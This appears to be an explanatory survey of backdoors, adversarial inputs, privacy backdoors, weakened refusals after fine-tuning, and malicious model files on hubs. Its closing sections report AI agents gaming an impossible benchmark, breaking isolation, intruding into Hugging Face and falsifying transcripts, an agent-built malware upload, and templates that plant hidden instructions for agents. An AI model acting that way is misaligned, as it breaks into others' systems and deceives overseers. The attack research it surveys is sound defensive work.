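
### BadBone and learned prompts

Visual prompt learning adapts an image model without changing its weights. The user assigns each new class to one of the model's existing outputs, so the output for a kind of fish might now stand for "car". The user then trains a border of coloured pixels that, when placed around every image, makes the model produce the fish output for cars. Because the weights stay frozen, it is not obvious how this kind of adaptation could activate a backdoor.

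In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) altered models so that the backdoor works only when an image has both a learned prompt, such as a border trained by the user, and the trigger, a small white square. In a ResNet50 adapted to small photographs of animals and vehicles, the attack success rate was 98.7%, compared with 12.4% for a clean model. It was 99.2% on house numbers and 96.9% on satellite images. The attack also worked when the user trained a patch on the image instead of a border.

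Without a learned prompt, the altered model put 0.10% of triggered ImageNet images in the target class, the same as a clean model. A perfect classifier would also put 0.10% there, because the 1,000 classes are equally common. Yang and colleagues report that the altered ResNet50 misclassified 24% of triggered images in the same test, but elsewhere they give its error rate on ordinary ImageNet images as 28%. The 24% figure looks like a mistake, because the trigger is unlikely to have made the model more accurate.

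A careful user who compared the download's accuracy with the published figure for the original model might notice a difference, because the altered model had an error rate of 28% and the clean ResNet50 had one of 24%. But a user who looked only at the new task would find the altered model more accurate. It classified 91% of the animal and vehicle photographs correctly, compared with 52% for the clean model, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures.

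The attacker still has to guess the user's task. Preparing the attack with a different collection of animal and vehicle photographs gave a success rate of 97.6%. Preparing it with pictures of faces gave 79%, but the adapted model classified only 11.5% of ordinary images correctly, which is close to chance for ten classes and too low for anyone to deploy it. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* adds that the attack also depends on the user following the publisher's recommended assignment of classes.

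### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, published their attack in November 2026. They wanted a backdoor that would activate when the user fine-tuned the whole encoder for a task quite different from its pretraining.

The attacker fine-tunes several clean models and looks for a faint pattern that fools them but not the original base model. This pattern becomes the trigger. The attacker then trains the encoder on the user's likely task and the backdoor together, and finally trains it to ignore the trigger. Learning the real task seems to matter because the backdoor then relies on features that the user's training preserves. Encoders that had learned the task better before release generally had stronger backdoors after fine-tuning.

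Jin and colleagues ran tests on images of house numbers, aerial photographs with "parking lot" as the target class, and tumour slides with "no tumour" as the target. The attacker and the user had different images from the same collection. The researchers also tested image versions of earlier attacks.

| Downstream task | Encoder | Poison-then-Hide | Hibernated Backdoor | FAB | Latent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
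| House numbers | ResNet18 | 7% → 54% | 12% → 54% | 100% → 52% | – |
| Aerial photographs | ResNet50 | 0% → 87% | 7% → 12% | 97% → 22% | 1% → 2% |
| Aerial photographs | CLIP | 6% → 60% | 2% → 2% | 100% → 2% | 1% → 2% |
| Tumour slides | ResNet50 | 58% → 98% | 83% → 97% | 63% → 97% | 55% → 51% |
| Tumour slides | CLIP | 13% → 73% | 55% → 53% | 100% → 60% | 46% → 49% |

*Attack success rate by the ordinary count, before and after full fine-tuning. Averages of five runs.*

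Poison-then-Hide was far ahead on aerial photographs, where clean accuracy was still 93% with ResNet50 and 95% with CLIP. It was practically tied with Hibernated Backdoor and FAB on house numbers, and on tumour slides with ResNet50. The paper's statement that older attacks often drop to 1–3% under full fine-tuning is true of some combinations, but not of these.

The figures from before fine-tuning are weaker evidence that the backdoor was dormant than they appear. At that point the Poison-then-Hide encoder with ResNet50 classified 2% of aerial photographs correctly, about the same as guessing among 45 classes. A model that can't yet do the task will seldom pick "parking lot" for any reason. Ning and colleagues ran a harder test, because their digit classifier was already over 99% accurate when the trigger had no effect on it.

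The stricter count is also necessary for the tumour results because there are only two classes. Jin and colleagues used both counts when they fine-tuned on slides from three hospitals and tested on a fourth.

| Attack, with ResNet50 | Ordinary count | Flips only |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 92% | 72% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 88% | 63% |
| FAB | 88% | 58% |

The trigger changed a correct "tumour" prediction to "no tumour" in 72% of the tumour images. The margin of error was 12 percentage points, so Poison-then-Hide's lead over Hibernated Backdoor is uncertain by this count. By the ordinary count, it had a small lead of 3.6 points over ten paired runs, which was unlikely to be due to chance. With the newer encoder DINOv2, Poison-then-Hide flipped 40% of tumour images, while clean accuracy was 99%.

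These images were small patches, and a whole slide contains thousands of them. The trigger is also a faint pattern across the entire image, so the attacker would probably need to alter the digital files rather than put a sticker on the glass.

LoRA didn't prevent the attack in the one run that Jin and colleagues tried. With ResNet18 on images of house numbers, the attack success rate was 55% by the ordinary count, about the same as with full fine-tuning, although LoRA trained only 2.5% of the weights. One run with a small encoder is too little evidence to tell how LoRA would affect other models, and FAB became much weaker with LoRA.

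A large amount of clean data didn't protect the user much either. When the attacker had only 3,000 house-number images and the user trained on about 200 times as many, the attack still succeeded 55% of the time. Several general defences failed to remove the backdoor reliably, though one designed for CLIP worked.

### When the attacker guesses wrong

The attack can fail completely when the user's images look different from those the attacker expected. Jin and colleagues prepared encoders with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and made the digit 2 the target. They then tried MNIST, which has the same ten digits handwritten.

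| User trains on | Tested on | Clean accuracy | Flips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.4% | 45.2% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.2% | 1.07% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 0.04% |

The user's model learned handwritten digits almost perfectly, so poor training can't explain the failure.

The attack still worked when the images changed less. Jin and colleagues prepared encoders with one collection of aerial photographs and fine-tuned them on another that also included parking lots. The trigger flipped the classification of 87% of the images with ResNet50 and 49% with CLIP. The attack on tumour slides worked even when the slides came from a different hospital, but the attacker had prepared it with slides of the same kind. An attacker targeting hospitals would therefore need to anticipate the type of tissue image and the "no tumour"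 class, which is not especially difficult if the encoder is advertised for pathology. Attacking every possible user of a general encoder would be much harder.

The user can also defeat the attack by accident. The attack success rate fell from almost 100% to zero when the clean training data included correctly labelled copies of all the images that the attacker had poisoned. It fell to 7% with copies of three-quarters of the images, and varied widely between runs with copies of a quarter or half. An attacker who uses a public dataset therefore risks failure if the user trains on the same one.

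Part of the attack's success might have nothing to do with tampering, because the attacker chooses a trigger that already fools some clean fine-tuned models. The main comparisons don't include a clean encoder tested with the same trigger. But the trigger had no effect once the user's data contained every poisoned image, which suggests that the altered weights caused most of the attack's success in that experiment.

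It is still unclear exactly why clean training activates the backdoor. Jin and colleagues prove that a user's fine-tuning will activate it if the training stays close enough to the attacker's simulation, but they say their mathematics does not explain the mechanism. Without an explanation, a company can't reliably predict from its training plan whether it is at risk.

### Evidence from public models

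Researchers carried out all the successful attacks described here in laboratory experiments, acting as both attacker and user. None of these studies reports finding such a backdoor in a model that someone else had published. Help Net Security also notes no record of BadBone in deployed systems.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of almost 3.3 million public repositories that found five malicious models. The attackers had used hidden programs and altered chat templates, the text patterns that format a user's prompts. A dormant backdoor needs neither, because it is stored entirely in the model's weights.

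The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. Few users would look for a backdoor that doesn't respond to its trigger until the model is fine-tuned, and a hospital that later saw a strange result might blame its own training. A small group could also carry out the attack. Jin and colleagues needed between half an hour and six hours on a single GPU for each run, so guessing the user's task is a bigger obstacle than getting enough computing power.

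## Adversarial inputs, data leaks and lost safeguards in adapted models

An adapted model can be unsafe even if nobody has planted a backdoor that makes it give wrong answers. An attacker can study a public base model and design inputs that fool private products built on it. A tampered base model can leak the data a company uses for fine-tuning, even while the product works correctly. Fine-tuning a chat model may also stop it from refusing dangerous requests, even if the training data is harmless.

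| Risk | What an attacker controls | What a tester can see |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The base model or some training data, and later the trigger | Normal answers unless the trigger is present |
| Adversarial input | Only the input | The weakness itself, by attacking a copy of the product |
| Privacy backdoor | The base model, and later some access to the fine-tuned one | Normal answers, perhaps slightly lower accuracy |
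| Lost safeguards | Nothing | Harmful answers to plainly worded requests |

### Inputs that copy another image's features

An *adversarial example* is an input with small, calculated changes that cause a model to make a mistake. Random noise seldom changes an image classifier's answer, as *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) notes, but a faint pattern designed to fool the classifier can. Attackers usually need the model's weights or many trial queries to find such a pattern. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, showed that access to a public pretrained model can be enough to attack a model adapted from it.

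Suppose an attacker wants the hospital's classifier to call a tumour image *x* healthy. The attacker picks an image *t* of healthy tissue and alters *x* into *x*′ so as to minimise

‖*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*t*)‖, while keeping the visible difference between *x*′ and *x* below a set limit

where *g* is the part of the base model that the hospital froze. As with feature collisions in poisoned data, later layers can't tell two images apart if their features match. Here, though, the attacker changes the image that the finished product receives and never touches the training data.

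Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of images for each of four tasks. Computing each altered image took about two minutes on one GPU.

| Task | Layers the user trained | Clean accuracy | Attacker's chosen class | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | Final layer | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | Final layer | 88.3% | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 | 96.2% | 43.7% | 95.4% |
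| 102 kinds of flower | All | 95.6% | 1.1% | 37.3% |

*The last two columns show how often the attack succeeded.*

The attack was less successful when the user had trained more layers, but the tasks also differed in their images, their base models and the amount of change allowed. Full fine-tuning barely helped in a classifier for ants and bees that the researchers built from a public tutorial. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with a frozen encoder and 87.4% after full fine-tuning. They think the training was too short and cautious to change the weights much. The test was also easier for the attacker because, with two classes, any mistake produces the class the attacker wants.

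The attacker has to know which base model a product uses. Wang and colleagues identified it by making a test image for each likely base, designed to make that base's encoder output features close to zero. The product's final layer computes *Wz* + *b*, so when the features *z* are close to zero, the class scores are close to the constants *b*, which were nearly equal for every class. The test image for the correct base therefore produced unusually even scores. On a scale from 0 (all scores equal) to 1 (completely unequal), inequality was at most 0.058 for matching bases and at least 0.443 for others. The method could distinguish two releases of the same Google model, but it failed when the product's developer had trained more than the final layer.

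The researchers tried two defences. One was to delete random pixels before classification, which cut the targeted attack's success on faces to 30% but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.6% to 91.4%. This did not work for irises, where deleting 2% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 52% and the attack still succeeded 56% of the time.

The other defence retrains the whole adapted model while pushing its features away from those of the base model. For face recognition, this reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to 31%, with an accuracy of 95.7%. For iris recognition, the success rate fell to 13% and accuracy rose to 91.0%. The defence also stopped the test images from revealing the base model. Retraining the face model took two hours instead of several minutes.

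Neither defence did much against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer. Such attacks still succeeded over 90% of the time. That matters for the hospital, because the only wrong answer for an image of a tumour is "no tumour". Wang and colleagues also suggested combining models built on different base models, but an attacker might be able to design one image that fools them all.

Later attacks need less knowledge of the product. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes an attack that uses only the encoder and no information about the user's classes. The attack lowered the accuracy of a classifier for small photographs by over 40%. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the attacker downloads a public encoder and tries to make any product built on it give a chosen answer, without knowing the product's task. Earlier attacks of this general kind had only tried to cause a mistake.

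Researchers no longer take for granted that full fine-tuning protects a model from attacks. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that attacks will still work after fine-tuning, and aims to strengthen an encoder once so that it protects many products without losing accuracy on unaltered inputs. Such assumptions and aims are weaker evidence than a measured success rate, so a company should run the attack on its own product. The company doesn't have to guess a secret trigger to do this, as it would when testing for a backdoor.

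### Base models that leak training data

A *privacy backdoor* is a change to a base model that makes the fine-tuned model reveal its training data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built "data traps", which are network units that each store one training example in their weights.

A toy example with two-pixel images shows how a trap works. The unit outputs *w* · *x* + *b* if this is positive and 0 if not, with *w* = (1, 1) and *b* = −0.8. For the image (0.2, 0.7), the output is 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the unit is active and training changes it. The training step subtracts *s* times the image from *w*, and *s* from *b*, where *s* depends on the learning rate and the model's error. If *s* = 2, *w* changes by (−0.4, −1.4) and *b* by −2. Anyone who knows the starting weights can divide the change in *w* by the change in *b* to recover the private image, (0.2, 0.7).

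After the step, *w* = (0.6, −0.4) and *b* = −2.8, so no image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can activate the unit again, and later training doesn't overwrite the stored image.

Feng and Tramèr put such traps in BERT and a vision transformer, a common type of image model. After full fine-tuning, they recovered recognisable grey versions of training photographs and nearly perfect sentences. The traps lowered accuracy somewhat, to 83% on photographs of objects and 78% on sorting questions by type. A user might not notice the drop without a clean model for comparison.

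A trap closes only if the model misclassifies the image it catches, which happens with probability of about 1 − 1/*C* for *C* classes. A trap therefore stays open about 1% of the time with 100 classes, but about half the time with two, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". A trap that stays open can ruin the whole model, so the researchers used fewer traps than there were classes. Under that rule, an attacker could use only one trap against the hospital's two-class classifier.

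The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read the traps, and the hospital might publish those weights or give them to a supplier. Feng and Tramèr also designed a backdoor for an attacker who can only send queries to the fine-tuned model. It reveals with certainty whether the user trained on one particular record. This attack, called *membership inference*, could reveal that someone was a cancer patient. They also rebuilt a whole training image from a small, simple network with fewer than 10,000 queries, but did not do so for the larger models.

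Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *Privacy Backdoors*, tampered with base models, both CLIP and large language models, to make membership inference easier using queries alone. Some of this risk exists without tampering. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.775 (0.5 is guessing) for telling training records from other records in language models fine-tuned with LoRA. It also finds that the existence of a pretrained base model increases the risk.

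Attackers can recover complete training text from a language model just by querying it. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained base models with 3 to 32 billion weights to answer a secret instruction by repeating questions from their training data. When a user fine-tuned such a model on private data, the same instruction made it repeat questions from that data. The researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word, and 94.9% when they knew how the questions began. In one comparison, they recovered 40% of the questions from a tampered Qwen model with 7 billion weights and at most 9% from a clean one.

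The tampered models did as well as clean ones on general tests. Asking a model to repeat its training questions can expose the tampering, but only if the request resembles the attacker's secret instruction. More fine-tuning made the leak worse, because the model memorised the private questions better.

The attack relies on a common default in training software, which teaches the model to predict the user's questions as well as the answers. Training only on the answers would probably prevent most of this leak with almost no downside, although the questions could still influence the model indirectly.

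Hospitals may also train a model together through *federated learning*, in which each hospital keeps its records and sends only weight updates to a central server. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) showed in *MineGrad* that a malicious server can recover private text and images from LoRA updates if it supplies a tampered base model and alters the LoRA matrices during training. The publisher of an ordinary downloaded model doesn't have this access to the training process. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a different federated attack, which fails if users apply LoRA to the layer that stores their data.

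### What differentially private training prevents

*Differentially private training* limits how much one example can change the weights and adds random noise. Apart from a small allowance for failure, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. This factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1, but almost 3,000 when ε = 8, which guarantees very little.

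Some developers accepted large values of ε because they thought real attackers would learn much less than the privacy guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered base model can bring the leak close to that limit. The guarantee still holds, so a small ε protects an individual record even if the base model is malicious. It does not hide facts that many records share, and it gives weaker protection to a patient who contributed many slides.

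Zhang and colleagues measured what this protection costs. They fine-tuned a tampered Llama model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 mathematics problems.

| Privacy setting | Problems solved | Average match with a real training question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 50.9% |
| ε = 100 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| ε = 8 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| ε = 4 | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Even ε = 100 stopped the model from repeating whole questions, although the formal privacy guarantee at that setting is practically worthless. This is consistent with the results on membership inference, because confirming that a known record was in the data is much easier than extracting an unknown one. But the number of correct answers fell by at least two-thirds, and training needed about 1.5 times as much memory and time. The model solved few problems to begin with, so the loss could be quite different on an easier task.

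### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence that customers can undo this training by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, then gave the models 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

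Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it answer nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened the models' safety, but less so. The researchers told OpenAI their findings before publishing.

The effect persists in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions, for *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed rose by at least 10 percentage points.

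| Model | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.7% | 34–59% | 54–84% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 3.1% | 23–34% | 41–71% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 24.3% | 46–92% | – |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2.1% | 13–22% | – |

*Share of harmful requests obeyed. The ranges cover only the versions in which it rose by at least 10 points.*

The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of data. With LoRA, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions of the seven main models, and coding instructions did so in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually had little effect, but the mathematics problems raised one model's rate by 23 to 35 points. Medical data also weakened refusals in the clean Llama model that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, so a hospital can't assume that such data is safe.

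Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safeguards more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers selected the harmless examples most similar to harmful ones, judged by the model's internal representations, and found that training on them made the model less safe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on audio data selected in a similar way raised the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards from single digits to as much as 87%. An ordinary customer wouldn't select data this way, so 87% is closer to a worst case.

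Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal features and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 versions. But just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to 38% of its original size in a typical version with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The models still represented the difference, but it had less effect on their responses. The experiment can't show that the change just before the answer caused the weaker refusals.

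They suggest using the first reading to monitor requests after fine-tuning, but it is less dependable than the near-perfect result implies. Even in the original models, the classifier flagged only 27 to 51% of harmful requests from collections it had not been trained on.

In a May 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues got different results from two ways of training models on harmless data. Deliberately overtraining models on ten question-answer pairs cut refusals from 74% to 6% in a 3-billion-weight Llama model and from 100% to 22% in a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. Screening the data for harmful content would not have prevented this. But ordinary LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples raised the Llama model's refusals from 82% to 95% and left the Qwen model's at 99%.

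The Alpaca result conflicts with that of Cao and colleagues, who used larger models and had language models judge the answers. Li and colleagues scored answers with the same crude word matching they used in their backdoor tests. This method counts nonsense as obeying, and it counts an answer that apologizes but then helps as a refusal.

### Remedies and their costs

Li and colleagues tested two ways to preserve safety training. One of them, SaLoRA, restricts LoRA's changes to directions that should not affect refusals. Training on harmless data did little damage, so SaLoRA only raised the Llama model's refusal rate from 95% to 99% and made no difference to the Qwen model's. When 250 of the 5,000 training examples were harmful, SaLoRA raised the rate from 4% to 16% for Llama and from 6% to 12% for Qwen.

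Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples. In a test where a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, it reduced harmful answers from 89% to 78.5% for Llama and from 90% to 77.5% for Qwen. Accuracy on the customer's task didn't fall, but the task had only two possible answers and accuracy without Lisa was 53%, little better than guessing. It is therefore still unclear how much Lisa would reduce the accuracy of a model that had learned its task well.

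A company can also repeat the fine-tuning, test each result and keep the safest. Cao and colleagues trained every combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, and the share of harmful requests obeyed differed by up to 26 percentage points between runs. But the typical difference was 5 points, too little to restore the safeguards of a model that obeys half of all harmful requests after fine-tuning.

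## Malicious code in model files and compromised model hubs

Opening a downloaded model can also compromise a computer. Some model files contain programs that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer, and these programs work even if the model's weights are harmless.

Unlike a backdoor, malicious code in a model file doesn't usually carry over when someone fine-tunes the model. If the hospital fine-tunes the model and saves the result, its software writes a new file, which normally doesn't include code hidden in the old one. By then, though, the code may have given an attacker control of the hospital's computer, which the attacker could use to copy patient records or alter the new model.

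Backdoors are stored in a model's weights as ordinary numbers, so no file format can prevent them, even a safe one that can stop code from running when the weights load.

### Why loading a model can run code

PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, traditionally saves models with *pickle*, Python's built-in method of storing objects. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of these name a function for Python to call. A harmless file might use one to turn a list of numbers into a matrix, but an attacker can name a function that starts another program. Python calls the function while it loads the file, before anyone uses the model. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, attackers have used such files to steal credentials and take control of computers.

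The *safetensors* format stores only *tensors*, which are blocks of numbers, and a short description giving each one's name, shape and position. The hospital's final layer from the first example has 768 weights of 4 bytes each, or 3,072 bytes in total. The loader copies those bytes into memory and never calls a function named in the file. It also rejects a file if the tensors don't exactly fill the space after the description, as Düzgün explains, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end.

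*GGUF*, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, also stores weights as plain numbers. But the programs that load it ignore anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can hide a malicious program there. The hidden program does nothing until something else starts it.

Some models have a new design that standard software can't build, so their publishers supply Python code for it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* gives the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 as an example, and examines about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. Users have to turn on a setting that lets this code run, and it then has the same access to the computer as their other programs. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't protect users from malicious custom code, because that code is in separate files.

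Other formats store a *computation graph*, the list of operations the software carries out when the model runs. Some operations in TensorFlow, another machine learning library, can read or write files. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes how attackers can misuse such operations to leak files or run code. Blocking them all is impractical because harmless models use them too.

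The chat template that formats a user's prompts is also a small program. Common programs for running GGUF models tightly restrict what the template can do, so it usually can't access the computer directly. But it can add instructions that the user never sees. If the model is an agent that can run commands, it may follow a hidden instruction to download malicious software. Safetensors models also have chat templates, usually in a separate file.

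### Malicious models found in 2026

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated Privacy Filter, a model released by OpenAI. The repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. It had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026).

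The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but also a suspicion that someone had inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy. Users also had to run the script, not just download it, for their computers to be infected. The number of victims could therefore be far lower. The Hacker News also lists six more repositories with a similar script, some named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

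On 26 November, Düzgün, who publishes at Malspark, ran the scan mentioned earlier, which covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The five malicious models had 2,428 downloads in total. All five were advertised as language models without the usual safeguards, and many people want such models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models without these safeguards on the site in July.

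Two of the five models came from one account and had 1,946 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). After its last tensor, each file contained a program for remotely controlling Windows computers. At first nothing started the program. On 26 November the account changed the chat templates so that the models began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. Copies downloaded before the change contained the program but not the command.

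The other three models, from a second account, had 482 downloads. The models' templates added a hidden instruction for agents to download and run a script when the user's message contained a common phrase. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of one model on Ollama, another service for downloading models. The copy's hash matched the malicious file's, and its page showed 173 downloads.

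In another November case, an AI agent published the malicious models. The security company JFrog discovered an account that uploaded a supposed version of Meta's Llama on 24 November, with a credential-stealing program in place of weights. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the program ran on the machine that had created it fourteen seconds after the upload and sent that machine's secrets, including a database password, to Hugging Face. The leaked data revealed an agent running on GPT-5.4.

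Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data from a real victim. One way the program could start was through custom loading code, which ran before the computer read any weights.

It is hard to tell from such cases how common malicious models are. Düzgün's five amount to about 1 in 650,000 repositories, but all of them were GGUF models. Ali and Case ran 105,000 models in many formats uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, or about 1 in 2,600. They found none among 40,000 models from two other hubs. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so some of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. One of these two had been online for three days and downloaded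 108 times when they detected it.

Small add-on files can be as dangerous as full models. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes supposed LoRA weights in pickle format that collected information about the computer and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had marked the repository as unsafe, but people could still download it on 5 May.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face itself. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

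METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this developed into an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

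The agents first took control of someone else's server and used it as a base. They then uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, whose computers process datasets automatically. The weaknesses they used resemble those in model files, because software that should only have read data ran code supplied with it. From those computers the agents collected credentials and moved into several of Hugging Face's internal systems, including the one that manages its source code.

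| | Hugging Face's findings |
|---|---|
| Reached | Internal systems and several service credentials |
| Read | Five customer datasets that seem connected to the benchmark; technical records of dataset searches |
| Verified clean | Container images and published software packages |
| No evidence of tampering | Public models, datasets and applications |

Most of these findings come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, before the company had finished checking whether the agents had accessed customers' data. Hugging Face gave the details about customers in a second account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. According to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion affected no other public models.

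Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. In either case, they had no obvious reason to change anyone's model. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the second account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The evidence that published models are unaltered is fairly good, but it comes from Hugging Face alone. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, partly from logs that the agents had left on the outside server, and compared them with its own records. METR, which studied the agents' behaviour, warned that its data missed a small part of their activity and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Hugging Face's own records are therefore probably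 more reliable.

An intruder with the same access but a different aim might have tried to alter a popular base model. Users could have detected the change without relying on Hugging Face if they already had a hash of the original file, or if the publisher had signed it.

### What happens to flagged models

Hugging Face shows users warnings from several security scanners, but people often use flagged models anyway. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) traced 16,977 models that the scanning service Protect AI had flagged.

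| Where the flagged models turned up | Number found |
|---|---|
| Code on GitHub, a site for sharing software | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages from projects that mention them | 185 |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 419, of which 43 also had flags |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 |

Only 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22%, appeared in any GitHub code. The most mentioned was a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software. The next was a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, which appeared in 449 repositories. Only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from it used safetensors.

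A flag means that an automated scanner found something potentially dangerous in a model, such as a function that a pickle file could misuse, but it doesn't prove that the model is malicious. YOLO11, a popular model for finding objects in images, is on the list even though its own developer, Ultralytics, published it. Ali and Case cite an earlier study, which used a different detection method, in which 84% of the flagged models were false alarms.

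Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as a measure of possible exposure, because a model's name can appear in a program's code even if nobody runs the program. They do not claim that attackers exploited these models. The figure of 419 fine-tuned models is not a count of infected files, since malicious code doesn't normally pass into a newly saved model.

Nguyen and colleagues searched 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns in how developers load models, and found no pattern that included checking a hash, a signature or the model's origin. Some programs tested a condition before loading the model, but only for purposes such as choosing which model to use or finding out whether a copy was already on the disk. The search was designed to find common patterns, so it could have missed a few careful projects. A company might also check its models before this code loads them.

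Nguyen and colleagues then compared the reported weakness of 289 flagged models with the code that loaded them. In 553 places, the code loaded a model in a way that matched its weakness. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off a protection the software offered, and another 272 used functions that had none. None of the 289 models was flagged for a backdoor, so these results concern dangerous files and not the behaviour of the weights.

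### What each defence proves

| Defence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe format | Loading the weights file won't run code from it | Whether the other files and the weights are safe |
| Scanning | The scanner found nothing it could recognise as dangerous | Whether it missed something |
| Pinned version | The user gets the version they chose | Whether that version was safe |
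| Hash | The file is identical to the one that someone recorded | Whether the recorded file was safe |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved the file | Whether that person is honest, and whether the weights are harmless |
| Record of origin | What the publisher declares about the data, code and base model | Whether the declaration is true and complete |

Scanning is useful because it takes little enough computing to run on every upload, but it can't guarantee safety. Each of the four established scanners that Ali and Case tested missed some of the 41 malicious models. Their own tool runs a model and monitors its effects on the computer, which took a median of 12.3 seconds. It gave no false alarms on a separate test set, but it can't detect code that does nothing harmful during the test.

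Another approach is to allow a pickle file to call only the functions that its type of model needs. Ali and Case describe such a system, which blocked all the malicious files in its test but also refused to load 20% of the harmless models. A hospital that uses only a few models might accept that error rate, but a hub with millions would get many complaints from users.

The hospital can also open a suspicious pickle file on a separate computer that has no patient records or network connection, save the weights there as safetensors, and move only the new file to its main system. The new file won't contain the pickle file's code, but it will still contain any backdoor in the weights.

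*Pinning* means requesting a particular version of a model instead of the latest. It would have helped with the two GGUF models whose chat templates changed on 26 November. A user who had pinned an earlier version would still have had the hidden program on disk, but not the template containing the request to start it. However, pinning delays security fixes too, so users need to review new versions from time to time.

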